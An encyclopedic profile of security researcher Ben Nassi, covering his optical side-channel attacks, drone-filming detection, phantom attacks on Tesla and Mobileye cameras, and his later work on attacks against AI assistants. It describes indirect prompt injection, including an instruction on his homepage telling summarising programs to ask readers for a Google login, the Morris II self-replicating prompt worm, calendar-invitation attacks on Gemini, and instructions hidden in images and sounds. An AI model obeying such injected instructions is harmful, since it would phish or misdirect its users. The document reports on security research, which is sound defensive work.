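# Ben Nassi: a security researcher's path from side channels and drones to attacks on AI assistants

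## Career: Ben-Gurion University, Cornell Tech, the Technion and Tel Aviv University

Ben Nassi is an Israeli computer security researcher on the faculty of Tel Aviv University's School of Electrical and Computer Engineering, where he heads the AdMin (Adversarial Minds) research group. Early in his career he studied how ordinary devices leak information through light and radio traffic, and how to fool the cameras in cars. Since 2023 he has worked mainly on the security of applications built on large language models. His university profile lists his research areas as AI security, side-channel attacks and cyber-physical systems (computers that sense or control physical things, such as drones).

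A side channel is a physical or measurable by-product of a system, such as light, timing or traffic volume, that reveals information its designers meant to keep secret. An attacker who uses one measures the device while it works instead of breaking the cipher or guessing the password.

A large language model (LLM) generates text from text, and in multimodal versions also from images or sound. Assistants such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot apply such a model to a user's own emails, documents and calendar. This exposes them to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the application reads for its user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The biographical text on Nassi's homepage includes an instruction telling any program that summarises the page to ask the reader for a Google login at a given link. He does not explain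 it there, but it is presumably a demonstration. An assistant that followed the instruction would show its user a phishing message.

### Degrees and posts

Most of the dates below come from Nassi's *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to early 2024. He took all three degrees at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in southern Israel: a BSc in computer science (2009 to 2013), then an MSc (2013 to 2015) and a PhD (October 2016 to July 2021) in software and information systems engineering. His master's thesis was on detecting drunkenness with wearable devices. Between the master's and the doctorate, he managed a project on the security of industrial control systems and, in 2016, did a software engineering internship at Google Cloud in Tel Aviv. The description "a former Google employee" in his biography on Black Hat's *Regional Review Board* page somewhat overstates this internship.

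Yuval Elovici supervised both theses. Nassi's doctoral thesis, on security and privacy "in the IoT era", dealt with everyday objects that now have sensors and a network connection. He stayed at Ben-Gurion as a postdoctoral researcher from August 2021 to January 2023 but changed subject to the robustness of artificial intelligence, which is how well a model withstands inputs designed to mislead it.

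From February 2023 to February 2024 he was a postdoc at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York, where Thomas Ristenpart hosted him. His work there with Ristenpart produced three 2024 conference papers listed in the computer science bibliography dblp, on the governance of encrypted messaging, attacks against end-to-end encrypted applications and leaks from password managers. Dblp also lists his first publication on language models, a July 2023 preprint with Eugene Bagdasaryan, Tsung-Yin Hsieh and Vitaly Shmatikov about instructions hidden in images and sounds. His move into LLM security therefore dates from his time in New York, although he had already spent a year and a half on the weaknesses of other AI models.

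His next post was a research fellowship at the Technion in Haifa. He held it on 30 December 2024, according to *Securing Modern Systems is More Challenging Than Ever* (2024), Tel Aviv University's notice for a seminar he gave that day. No source gives the fellowship's start date, but Nassi lists a 2023 Viterbi Fellowship for future faculty members from the Technion's electrical and computer engineering faculty, so the arrangement was probably in place before he left New York.

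The seminar took place at Tel Aviv University, which hired him six months later. Its *Faculty of Engineering Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives 1 July 2025 as the start of his appointment. The faculty introduced him there as a specialist in practical cryptography and hardware-based security and listed AI-powered systems last among his topics, whereas his own profile lists AI security first. On his homepage, Nassi names one doctoral student and two master's students in his group, one of whom he supervises jointly with Avishai Wool. He also works as a freelance consultant, according to the biography in another seminar notice, Bar-Ilan University's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026).

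### Who paid for the work, and who did it

Nassi began working on industry projects as an undergraduate. Between 2012 and 2014 he was a researcher at Deutsche Telekom's innovation laboratory at Ben-Gurion University, where he used telephone call records to estimate the number of pedestrians in streets. From 2018 he managed one project a year at Cyber@BGU, the university's cybersecurity centre, each with a Japanese electronics company.

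| Year | Partner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Fujitsu | Attack scenarios for connected devices |
| 2019 | Fujitsu | New threats from drones |
| 2020 | Toshiba | Phantom attacks on autonomous cars |
| 2021 | Toshiba | Phantom attacks without a projector |
| 2022 | Fujitsu | Watermarking of AI models |
| 2023 | Fujitsu | Robustness of object detectors |

In this work, a phantom is an image, such as a projected figure, that a car's software mistakes for a real object. The table closely matches his publications, which include a paper on phantoms from 2020, a survey of drone security from 2021 and a preprint on watermarking from 2022. The companies did not necessarily choose these topics, since dblp lists a 2019 preprint by Nassi and colleagues on deceiving a driver-assistance camera, from the year before the first Toshiba project. The products he attacked were made by firms other than these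 partners, chiefly Tesla and Mobileye. Nassi names the partners but not how much they paid, so the share of the research they financed is unknown.

Nassi had a Negev-Faran scholarship during his doctorate (2018 to 2021) and, in 2022, an Urban Tech Hub fellowship for postdocs from the Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute at Cornell Tech. His research had led to two patents by early 2024, one on using radio transmissions to detect whether a drone is filming a particular place and one on verifying signatures with wrist-worn devices.

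Students did much of the work, and some were very junior. Etay Iluz, the second author of the paper on extracting cryptographic keys from video, was an undergraduate advisee. A co-author of the 2021 study on recovering sound from a device's power indicator LED came to Nassi through Magshimim, a programme for high-school pupils. This fits the attacks he favoured, which need an idea and off-the-shelf equipment more than a large laboratory.

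### Collaborators

Elovici is by far Nassi's most frequent co-author. dblp lists 18 journal, conference and workshop publications by Nassi up to the end of 2023, and Elovici co-authored all of them. He co-authored two of the seven from 2024 and 2025. Ben-Gurion University's *Prof. Yuval Elovici* page lists trends in cyber threats and the security of AI systems among his interests, so the drop in joint publications owes more to Nassi's change of institution than to a difference over subject matter.

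Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption scheme, joined the two of them on several early studies, including a 2017 preprint on hijacking office scanners, work on detecting spying drones, and Lamphone, which recovers sound from the vibrations of a light bulb. Boris Zadov co-authored all the papers in which the group recovered speech or cryptographic keys from light.

Ron Bitton worked with Nassi on both the older research and the newer. He co-authored the 2021 drone survey and a 2023 paper on what an attacker can learn from an AI model's response time. By 2024, when he worked with Nassi on Morris II, a self-replicating prompt that spreads between AI email assistants, Bitton was at the software company Intuit.

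Stav Cohen, the first-named author of the Morris II work, is a doctoral student in the Technion's Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences who has also joined the AI security company Zenity. Cohen was a research intern at Cornell Tech from August to November 2023, during Nassi's postdoc, and the worm project began in that internship, according to the American Technion Society's *A New Cyberattack Is Worming Its Way In* (2024). In 2025 Cohen, Nassi and Or Yair of SafeBreach, a company that sells simulated attacks for testing defences, published an attack on Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations.

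Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and widely read security writer, commented on Nassi's research before collaborating with him. In *Power LED Side-Channel Attack*, Schneier (2023) called the extraction of keys from footage of a power LED "really nice work", but listed its practical limitations and told readers not to expect real-world key recovery "anytime soon". In January 2026, Schneier, Nassi and Oleg Brodt released a preprint on promptware, Nassi's term for prompts engineered to act as malware inside an LLM application.

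### Black Hat and the academic conferences

Nassi presents his results to both academics and the security industry, which gathers at conferences such as Black Hat and DEF CON. He joined the review board for Black Hat Europe in 2022 and the one for Black Hat Asia in 2023, and as of May 2026 he still described himself as a member of both.

The board chooses the talks. Its members judge each submission on uniqueness, expertise and accuracy and often question the researchers about their claims, according to Black Hat's *Briefings Call for Papers* (2022). They give priority to new research and reject product pitches. Members also advise on the event's general direction, according to SafeBreach (2024), which was announcing that one of its vice presidents had joined the European board. The board picked 42 Briefings for the December 2025 event in London, Black Hat (2025) reported.

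Specialists review Black Hat Briefings, which Black Hat (2026) calls "peer-reviewed", but they assess much less material than reviewers of an academic paper do. Applicants to this year's European event submit an abstract of 75 to 300 words, a detailed outline, a statement of what is new, the disclosure status of any vulnerability and a video of the speaker (Black Hat, 2026). A white paper is optional and cannot replace any of these. The finished talk lasts 30 or 40 minutes.

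The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, or CCS, is one of the leading academic venues. Its reviewers read papers of up to twelve pages plus references, with the authors' names removed. Its 2025 *Call for Papers* also required authors whose claims depend on code, models or data to make them available to reviewers or justify not doing so. Reviewers could send a promising paper back for further minor experiments.

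The conflict rules also differ in detail. CCS excludes committee members from judging papers by people at their own institution or by co-authors of the past two years. In its 2022 call, Black Hat mentioned an agreement that binds board members to rules of confidentiality and conduct, but did not explain how the board treats a member's own proposal. This is relevant to Nassi, who spoke at Black Hat Europe in 2023 while on its board. He also served on the CCS programme committee in 2022 and 2023.

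A place at Black Hat is therefore good evidence that experienced practitioners found a result new and believable, but weaker evidence that anyone checked the measurements. Nassi's main results differ in how much academic review they have had. He showed the video attack on power LEDs at Black Hat USA in August 2023, and it then passed academic review for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P). The Morris II paper appeared at CCS in 2025. The calendar-invitation study went to Black Hat USA and DEF CON in August 2025, but dblp listed it only as a preprint when it last updated his entry, on 17 February 2026.

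Nassi's own totals for his talks and papers differ slightly from the published lists. On his homepage, where the latest entries are from 2025, he claims seven Black Hat talks but lists six: the United States in 2020, 2023 and 2025, Asia in 2021 and 2022, and Europe in 2023. He also counts six papers at S&P, four at CCS and one at USENIX Security, another leading academic conference. His dblp entry from February 2026 lists five, four and two respectively. The sixth S&P paper may be one from a workshop attached to the 2023 symposium.

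### Awards

His best-known prize is the 2023 Pwnie Award for Best Cryptographic Attack, which he received for the work on power LED video. The Pwnie Awards are annual, partly satirical awards in the security community. According to Pwnie Awards' *Pwnie Award Winners 2023* (2023), the category is for the most impactful attack on real-world systems and calls for "a meaningful break in a system actually deployed". The experiments used commercial products, but Schneier had doubted in June 2023 that the break was meaningful outside a laboratory.

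Nassi lists Lamphone as a runner-up for two 2020 Pwnie Awards, Most Innovative Research and Most Epic Achievement. The organisers instead list it as a nominee for Most Innovative Research, one of at least eight. That award went to TRRespass, an attack on computer memory chips, and Most Epic Achievement went to the security researcher Guang Gong. Nassi was also a runner-up three times at CSAW, a student cybersecurity competition, for drone detection in 2019 and for Lamphone and the phantom attacks in 2020.

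## Recovering information from light and encrypted drone video

Nassi's early side-channel experiments measured how much information an outsider could recover from stray light or from the size and timing of encrypted traffic. In the first of the four main experiments, the outsider is the person being spied on, who benefits from the leak.

### Drones' Cryptanalysis

A camera drone sends live video to its pilot over a first-person-view channel. On almost every such drone under $100, and on some professional models, this channel is a Wi-Fi link, which the drone can encrypt. Radar, cameras and microphones can detect a nearby drone. But in *Game of Drones*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2018) pointed out that these sensors can't show whether the pilot is taking a selfie or filming a neighbour's window, because the only difference may be where the camera points. To detect filming, they made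 the target flicker and looked for the flicker in the encrypted traffic. Adi Shamir came up with the idea, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Researchers Develop Method to Detect Peeping Drones*.

The method works because of video compression. The drone's encoder occasionally sends a complete picture and otherwise sends only what has changed, so a changing scene needs more data than a still one. Encryption scrambles the data but leaves the packets' lengths and arrival times visible, so an observer can still see the traffic rate rise and fall with the amount of change in the picture.

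Suppose a resident fixes a light to a window and switches it on and off three times a second. The video from a drone filming the window then changes six times a second, and each change produces a burst of data. The resident records the drone's packets with an ordinary Wi-Fi card in monitor mode, which picks up passing traffic without joining the network, and adds up the bytes in each thirtieth of a second. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, then shows a peak at 6 Hz, and another at 3 Hz if switching the light on produces more data than switching it off. Both peaks disappear if the camera turns away.

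The resident chose the rhythm and knows which frequency to look for, so the recording can be short. A recording of T seconds can generally separate frequencies 1/T hertz apart, so two seconds are enough to distinguish 6 Hz from 5.5 Hz.

The method in the 2018 preprint needed ten seconds of network traffic. *Drones' Cryptanalysis*, the version published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, cut this to about two or three seconds. Its abstract, on Ben-Gurion University's *Yuval Elovici* page, contrasts a drone delivering pizza with one peering at somebody in the shower. The early tests used a DJI Mavic, with a house and a person as targets. The group also mounted a flickering siren on a car, filmed it with a drone, and found the rhythm of the flicker in the drone's network traffic.

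Others had already extracted information from encrypted video. Nassi and colleagues cite work that identified Netflix films from eight minutes of traffic, and a 2015 study that detected hand movements and lights going on or off from the traffic of an internet-connected camera. Those researchers captured the data from inside the network. With the drone method, the observer works from outside the network and creates the signal instead of waiting for one.

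The method works only if the resident already knows that a drone is nearby and the camera has the flickering object in view. A manufacturer could probably defeat it by padding the video to a constant data rate, though this would waste bandwidth. A match shows that the drone's camera was streaming the target, but it does not identify the pilot. The claim, quoted in Security Sales & Integration, that a victim "can now legally prove" a neighbour's spying therefore overstates the evidence.

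Padding would also leave the person on the ground worse off. Nassi, Bitton and colleagues (2021) described this kind of conflict in *SoK*, their survey of attacks on commercial drones and attacks that use them. They concluded that nobody had yet developed the technology needed to protect either drones or society from the other, and argued that better security and privacy for drones means less for society, and vice versa. That is too strong as a general rule, since a drone that resists hijacking is safer for everyone, but it fits the flicker method well. A forerunner of the survey, *SoK* (2019), dealt mainly with detecting and disabling drones and asked whether the benefits of letting them fly over populated areas were worth the risk.

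Birnbach, Baker and colleagues also worked on spying drones. Their paper *#PrettyFlyForAWiFi* (2021) addressed how to detect privacy invasion by drones under real-world conditions.

Nassi had used a drone as an attack tool in earlier research. The 2019 Xerox Day attack sends commands to malware already inside an isolated network by shining light at an office scanner. In one demonstration, the light came from a laser on a drone.

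### Lamphone

The next experiment recovered sound from the movement of a light bulb. Sound changes the air pressure around the bulb, which makes it swing very slightly. An eavesdropper outside points a telescope at the bulb, and a photodiode on the telescope converts the light into a voltage that changes as the bulb moves towards and away from the sensor. A laptop then converts the voltage back into sound.

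In the 2020 preprint *Lamphone*, Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues first measured how much sound moves a hanging LED bulb. They taped a motion sensor to the bulb and played tones from a centimetre away. The bulb swung by 0.005 to 0.06 degrees, and its tip moved by 0.3 to 0.95 millimetres. They also sounded an air horn beside the bulb, and the horn's 518 Hz note appeared in the light. The horn has no electronics, so the effect had to come from air pressure rather than electrical interference.

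Recovering speech took four steps:

1. Filter out the bulb's own flicker, which mains electricity causes at 100 Hz and its multiples.
2. Scale the signal to a standard range.
3. Estimate the background noise and subtract it.
4. Amplify the higher frequencies, to which the bulb responds weakly.

These are standard techniques that need no training data and can run in real time. The closest earlier method, the 2014 "visual microphone", recovered speech from high-speed video of objects such as a bag of crisps but took hours to process a few seconds of it.

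For the main test, the group played recordings in a third-floor office and put the telescope on a pedestrian bridge 25 metres away. The building's glass façade dimmed the light, and the bridge vibrated because it stood over a railway. Google's speech recognition software still correctly transcribed the recovered sentence, "We will make America great again". The music apps Shazam and SoundHound both recognised "Let It Be" and "Clocks". The sentence's intelligibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 with a 10-centimetre telescope and 0.70 with a 35-centimetre one.

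In another respect the test was very easy, because the loudspeakers were one centimetre from the bulb, much closer than people normally are to a ceiling lamp when they talk. The preprint gives no sound level for the recordings from the bridge. The experiment proved the physical effect, but it was weak evidence that anyone could overhear a conversation this way.

The version of *Lamphone* presented at USENIX Security (Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues, 2022) was largely a response to this problem. The researchers replaced the hanging bulb with a desk lamp, which people sit next to, and set the attack in a home office during a video call. They moved the speakers back to 25 or 50 centimetres and fixed the volume at 75 decibels, which they give as the typical level of a virtual meeting.

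It is harder to recover information from a desk bulb than from a hanging bulb because the desk bulb moves less. It moved by 17 to 55 thousandths of a millimetre. For small angles, the distance a bulb's tip moves is roughly the angle multiplied by the distance to the pivot. The largest movements in the two papers imply that the pivot is about 90 centimetres from the tip of the hanging bulb and about 9 centimetres from the tip of the desk bulb, which swings only from its socket.

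The eavesdropper therefore needs a finer analog-to-digital converter, which turns the voltage into numbers. The smallest change a converter can register is R/(2^B − 1), where R is its voltage range and B its number of bits. The 16-bit converter in the first study had a range of 20 volts, so its smallest step was about 300 microvolts. At nine metres, the researchers expected the desk bulb's smallest movements to change the voltage by less than 3 microvolts, so they switched to a 24-bit converter with a step of 0.6 microvolts.

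They then played the same sentence again and measured its intelligibility:

| Sensor to bulb | Speakers 25 cm from bulb | Speakers 50 cm from bulb |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.522 | 0.457 |
| 25 m | 0.487 | 0.400 |
| 35 m | 0.454 | 0.362 |

The researchers rate the quality as fair at up to 35 metres when the speakers are 25 centimetres from the lamp, but only up to 15 metres when they are 50 centimetres away. The abstract gives only the 35-metre figure, but 15 metres is safer to quote because the threat model allows a victim to sit up to 50 centimetres from the bulb. *Lamphone*, an undated manuscript by Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues, reported good intelligibility at 45 metres for speech at 80 decibels, but the USENIX paper does not repeat that claim.

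The frequency range is a more serious limit than the distance. At ten metres, the strong part of the signal ended at about 400 Hz with the speakers at 25 centimetres and about 340 Hz at 50 centimetres. Vowels have much of their energy in that range, but consonants are above 500 Hz, according to the group's preprint. The distance test used only one famous slogan, and a listener who already knows it can fill in the missing consonants. An eavesdropper on an unfamiliar conversation would have to guess many of them.

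The group also tested other sentences at close range to compare Lamphone with earlier methods. With six sentences played at 95 decibels from 2.5 metres away, Lamphone roughly matched the visual microphone, with an average intelligibility of 0.69 against 0.68. It did better on one of the other quality measures and worse on two. In a second comparison, at 85 decibels, Lamphone had a much better signal-to-noise ratio than a method that uses a computer's hard drive as a microphone.

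Nassi's group later applied the same idea to light reflected from shiny, lightweight objects. They presented this attack, the Little Seal Bug, in 2022 and published it at a workshop in 2023.

### Glowworm

Glowworm uses the same telescope and photodiode but points them at a power LED, the small light that shows a device is on. Many manufacturers connect this LED directly to the device's power line. When a loudspeaker plays a sound, the current it draws varies, which shifts the voltage slightly and makes the LED brighten and dim. The flicker is generally too faint for the eye to see, according to SoS-VO's *New 'Glowworm Attack' Recovers Audio From Devices' Power LEDs*, but a photodiode can detect it.

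In *Glowworm Attack*, Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues recovered speech with good intelligibility from 15 metres and fair intelligibility from 35. About half of the devices they examined leaked this way, including Google smart speakers, Logitech computer speakers and two models of the Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. The researchers informed the manufacturers.

Glowworm depends on circuit design, so nothing has to vibrate as it does in Lamphone. This removes the need for a loud sound close to a bulb, which is Lamphone's most awkward condition. The LED does not have to be on the speaker, since the group recovered a sentence from the light on a TP-Link USB hub. But Glowworm reveals only what the speakers play. An eavesdropper on a video call would hear the remote participants but not the person in the room, whose voice does not pass through the speakers. Lamphone could in principle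 pick up both, although the published tests used loudspeakers, not people talking.

Nassi and colleagues say on the project's web page that an attacker could not use a video camera instead of a photodiode, because a camera takes too few frames per second to capture sound. Two years later, they got around the same limit in an attack on cryptographic keys.

### Keys from a video of an LED

Cryptographic calculations also change a device's power consumption. Nassi and colleagues used a photodiode to read these changes from power LEDs and recovered keys from up to 25 metres away, in work they presented at CCS in 2023 as "optical cryptanalysis". MIT CSAIL's abstract for Nassi's talk *Extracting Secret Keys from a Device's Power LED Using COTS Video Cameras* traces this line of research back to the first timing attack in 1996, which was followed by attacks through power consumption, electromagnetic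 radiation and sound.

The video version replaces the photodiode with an ordinary camera. Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes each frame one row at a time from top to bottom, so each row records a slightly later moment than the row above it. If the LED fills the whole frame, every row becomes a separate reading of its brightness. At 60 frames per second and about a thousand rows per frame, the camera takes about 60,000 readings a second, or one every 17 microseconds. One reading per frame would be far too few to time a calculation. Nassi, Iluz and colleagues (2023) did this with an iPhone 13 and with an internet-connected security camera.

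The readings show when a calculation starts and stops, and so how long it took. That duration reveals a key only if the software's running time depends on secret values. *Video-Based Cryptanalysis*, by Nassi, Iluz and colleagues, therefore relied on two flaws that other researchers had already found, Minerva and Hertzbleed.

Minerva, which researchers disclosed in 2019, affects some implementations of the signature scheme ECDSA. For each signature, the device picks a fresh random number k and publishes two numbers, r and s, where

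s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n.

Here d is the secret key, h is a digest of the signed message and n is a public constant. Vulnerable code finishes sooner when k begins with zeros, so the attacker can infer from an unusually fast signature that k is small. Rearranging the equation gives k = s⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n. The attacker must also know the signatures and messages, which leaves d as the only other unknown. Each fast signature narrows down d, because the correct key must make k small in all of them. With enough fast signatures, the attacker can find the key using lattice reduction, a standard method.

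The group used this method to recover a 256-bit ECDSA key from a smart card by filming the card reader's LED with a security camera 16 metres away. Hackread reported that the camera needed a direct line of sight and 65 minutes of recording. It probably took that long because only about one k in 256 begins with eight zero bits.

Hertzbleed, disclosed in 2022, exploits the way processors change speed according to how much power they use. The researchers applied it to SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attacker sends the device specially constructed messages. Depending on the next bit of the key, some of these fill the calculation with zeros, which saves power and lets the processor run faster. The group recovered a 378-bit SIKE key from a Samsung Galaxy S8 by using an iPhone to film the power LED of a pair of Logitech speakers plugged into the USB hub that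 was charging the phone.

The SIKE result had little practical value even when it appeared. Mathematicians had broken SIKE outright in July 2022 with a method that needs no measurements, so nobody should have been using it by 2023. The ECDSA result matters more because ECDSA is widely used, but the attack works only on devices with the Minerva flaw. Both attacks were new in how they took measurements. Timing a smart card had previously required special equipment or access to the card or its reader, and the group showed that a commercial camera across a large room can be enough.

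### Favourable conditions and countermeasures

All these attacks need favourable conditions. Each optical attack needs a clear view of a bulb or an LED, Lamphone needs loud speech next to the lamp, and the key-recovery attacks need flawed software. Nassi and his co-authors acknowledge much of this in their papers.

In the 2022 *Lamphone* paper, the researchers reply that the quality of the recovered sound depends on the equipment, which an attacker can improve. A wider telescope collects more light, and using N sensors improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N. They also compare Lamphone with Gyrophone, a method of recognising spoken words from a phone's motion sensor. Gyrophone did little better than guessing in 2014, but a related method reached 99% accuracy by 2020.

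The equipment argument is sound but limited, since four sensors only double the ratio. The comparison with Gyrophone is less convincing because the later method picked isolated words from a fixed list, which is much easier than recovering free conversation. The researchers also suspect that intelligence agencies already knew how to listen through light bulbs. They offer no direct evidence, but cite the long history of desk lamps and a Soviet bug that used radio technology decades before scientists published it.

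Most of the defences are cheap. A curtain or a windowless room blocks Lamphone, and a heavier or dimmer bulb weakens it. Potential victims cannot rely on detecting the attack because its sensor only receives light, unlike a laser microphone, which emits a detectable beam. Hackread notes that black tape over the LED stops the video attack, and manufacturers could add capacitors to smooth out the changes in power. Either measure should also work against Glowworm, which reads the same kind of light. The most thorough way to protect cryptographic keys is to use software whose running time does not depend on secret values, which also protects against other timing attacks.

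The extensions Nassi lists in his CV are by his own group. Besides the Little Seal Bug, they include a 2022 magazine article on recovering speech from desktop speakers and two 2021 papers on spying drones, one of which analyses the traffic over time instead of by frequency.

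## From misleading car cameras to misleading language models

In the experiments with light and drone video, Nassi's group recorded signals that devices gave off. In their work on cars, they put false signals in front of a camera and watched how the car reacted.

### Phantom of the ADAS

A driver-assistance system, or ADAS, reads a car's cameras and other sensors to warn the driver, steer or brake. It finds pedestrians, vehicles and signs with an object detector, an AI model trained on labelled pictures. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) showed that two commercial systems treat a flat image, or phantom, as a real object even when it appears for less than half a second. The researchers attribute this to detectors mostly matching shapes, edges and colours, and to training data that contained no projections labelled as fakes.

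One of the systems was Tesla's Autopilot, in a Model X with two generations of hardware (HW 2.5 and HW 3). The other was the Mobileye 630 PRO, which vehicles such as the Mazda 3 use, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. The group first used a projector. When they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road, a Tesla with its cruise control set to 18 miles per hour braked to 14. A projected road sign made the Mobileye device show the driver the wrong speed limit.

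They then simulated a hacked digital billboard. On a campus road, they used a 42-inch television to play a McDonald's advertisement with a stop sign inserted in one corner for half a second. The Tesla, which had the newer hardware and was driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road.

To find the shortest phantom that worked on the Tesla, the group projected a stop sign onto a white screen two metres from the car for one to 24 frames, at 24 frames per second. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than about 0.42 seconds, or ten frames. The Mobileye device needed only an eighth of a second, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a republished WIRED report. The paper's abstract mentions objects that appear "for a few milliseconds", but even a single frame in the Tesla test lasted about 41 milliseconds. A driver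 might well notice a sign that stays for half a second, so the researchers also wrote an algorithm that places the sign where a viewer is least likely to look.

Their proposed defence, GhostBusters, needs only the car's camera. When the object detector reports a sign, four small neural networks each judge one aspect of it:

- context: whether a sign belongs in these surroundings
- surface: whether it looks like a sign's face or like the wall or tree behind a projection
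- light: whether it reflects light as a real sign would
- depth: whether it has any.

The system combines the four judgements and reached a true-positive rate of 0.994 with the threshold set for no false positives. It cut the phantoms' success rate from between 81.2% and 99.7% to 0.01% when added to seven road-sign detectors from the research literature. The group could not install it in the Tesla or the Mobileye device, so its effect on a commercial system is unknown.

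The Tesla also had radar, which should have found nothing where the phantom was. Nassi told WIRED that Tesla relies on the camera alone if it shows an obstacle, and that a car that ignored whatever its other sensors missed would "probably have some accidents". Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, objected that a picture on a billboard would not fool lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The group had not tested any car with lidar, so they had no evidence against this, but his point doesn't help people whose cars rely mainly on cameras.

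According to Security Affairs, the researchers kept Tesla and Mobileye informed from early May to 19 October, before going public in early 2020. Tesla later replied that Autopilot is only for "a fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, a co-author, answered that people do not use Autopilot that way. Neither company responded to WIRED.

*bAdvertisement* (2022), by Nassi and three colleagues, describes a printed version of the phantom attack. The attacker breaks into a printing house's network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it goes to press. Staff and drivers overlook the sign, but a driver-assistance system reads it. The attacker never has to visit the road, but the printed sign leaves physical evidence for investigators, unlike a flashed one.

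### PaniCar

A detector can also stop detecting a real car. Feldman, Shams and colleagues investigated this in *PaniCar* (2025) after 16 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles.

They bought flashing lights online, mounted them on a car and filmed it with the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems: a Tesla Model 3, a system from an unnamed "manufacturer C" and five cheaper devices. They then ran the footage through four widely used detectors. A detector gives each object a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the system ignores objects below a chosen threshold. In the Tesla footage, the car scored above 0.9 with the lights off. With them on, the score fluctuated and fell below 0.4 in at least three of the detectors. One detector gave the car 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

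To find the cause, the group used a method from their side-channel work. The confidence score rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a photodiode pointed at the lights measured the same frequency. The flashes cause lens flare, which changes the car's colours in the picture and disrupts the detector.

The effect was strongest in the dark and depended on which lights were used. With blue lights, one detector still found the car in 90% of frames at a strict score threshold of 0.9. With red and blue lights, its score fell below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame did not make up for the missed detections.

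The proposed fix, Caracetamol, passes each frame through a filter that removes flare and then through a copy of the detector retrained on night scenes with artificial flashes. The original detector also examines the untouched frame, so that nothing it would have found gets lost. The researchers tested the filter and retrained detectors on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles:

| Detector | Average confidence before | After | Share of detections above 0.5 before | After |
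|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 51% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.81 | 71% | 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.56 | 47% | 56% |

These averages combine detectors that responded differently. Retraining alone brought Faster R-CNN to 0.80, so the filter added almost nothing. YOLOv3 became much steadier, but the share of its detections with confidence above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. The filter and retrained detector together processed 27 to 50 frames a second, but the full design also runs the original detector, which this timing leaves out.

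Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test Tesla's own detector or footage from the crashes. Driver distraction had already emerged as a primary cause of the crashes, and the researchers cannot explain why the cars' radar missed the parked vehicles. The study therefore identifies only a plausible contributing factor. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". Tesla thanked them but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. The paper records no reply from the other manufacturers.

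PaniCar appeared in 2025, but Nassi lists Elad Feldman as a master's student from 2021, working on protecting driver-assistance systems from "epileptic syndrome". The car research therefore overlapped with the work on language models.

### Timing an object detector

In 2023 Nassi's group combined side channels with attacks on AI models. In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who can send pictures to a detector, see the labels it returns and measure how long each answer takes, but cannot see its confidence scores or internal workings.

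That time reveals roughly how confident the detector is. Its neural network usually draws several overlapping boxes around one object, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the best box and discards the rest. The time this step takes is roughly proportional to o × B, where o is the number of objects and B the number of boxes. A confident detector draws more boxes, so it takes longer. The attacker can estimate the neural network's running time from blank pictures and subtract it, because that time depends only on the picture's size.

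Repeating an object across the picture makes the signal clearer. The correlation between the number of boxes and the time rose from 0.83 with a single copy to 0.90 with a grid of 49. It was only slightly lower when the researchers measured over a network connection.

They used the leak to hide objects from YOLOv3. In each round, the attacker tries 20 patterns of random noise on the picture, times the detector's response to each, and shifts the picture towards those that took less time, until the detector no longer reports the object. On 280 images, this required much smaller changes than the same algorithm without timing, which used only the detector's labels. This comparison shows that timing helps, but it doesn't show whether the attack beats the best label-only methods.

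The researchers also used timing to infer whether a set of pictures had been part of the training data. About 6.8% of training pictures exceeded a chosen time limit, compared with 2.9% of other pictures. This difference is too small to reveal much about one picture, but it can show whether a large set was in the training data. The attacker must already have some pictures known to be in the training data and some known not to be.

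Biton and colleagues describe themselves as the first to attack machine learning through timing, although they cite an earlier study that did so with physical access to microcontrollers. Their attack works only on detectors that use non-maximum suppression, which newer designs do not use. They propose future work on generative language models, whose response times also vary.

### Injection attacks on encrypted applications

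One of Nassi's papers with Ristenpart's group, "Injection Attacks Against End-to-End Encrypted Applications", appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, with Andrés Fábrega as the first of six authors, according to dblp. "Injection" here means getting content the attacker chose into a victim's data, and the attacks don't involve an AI model.

The attacker sends the victim messages, which the victim's application stores with private ones and encrypts in a backup. If the attacker can also see the encrypted backup, they learn something about the private content from the backup's length. The researchers demonstrated this on WhatsApp, assuming the attacker already had access to the victim's Google or Apple account. As in the drone experiments, the attacker supplies a known input and infers information from the size of the encrypted data.

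### Hidden instructions in images and sounds

Nassi's first study of language models, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023), used "injection" in a different sense, to mean hiding instructions in pictures and audio clips so that a chatbot would follow them when a user asked about the file. The victim is the user, who might have received the picture by email or found it on a website. The attacker needs a copy of the model, including its weights, but does not need to see the conversation.

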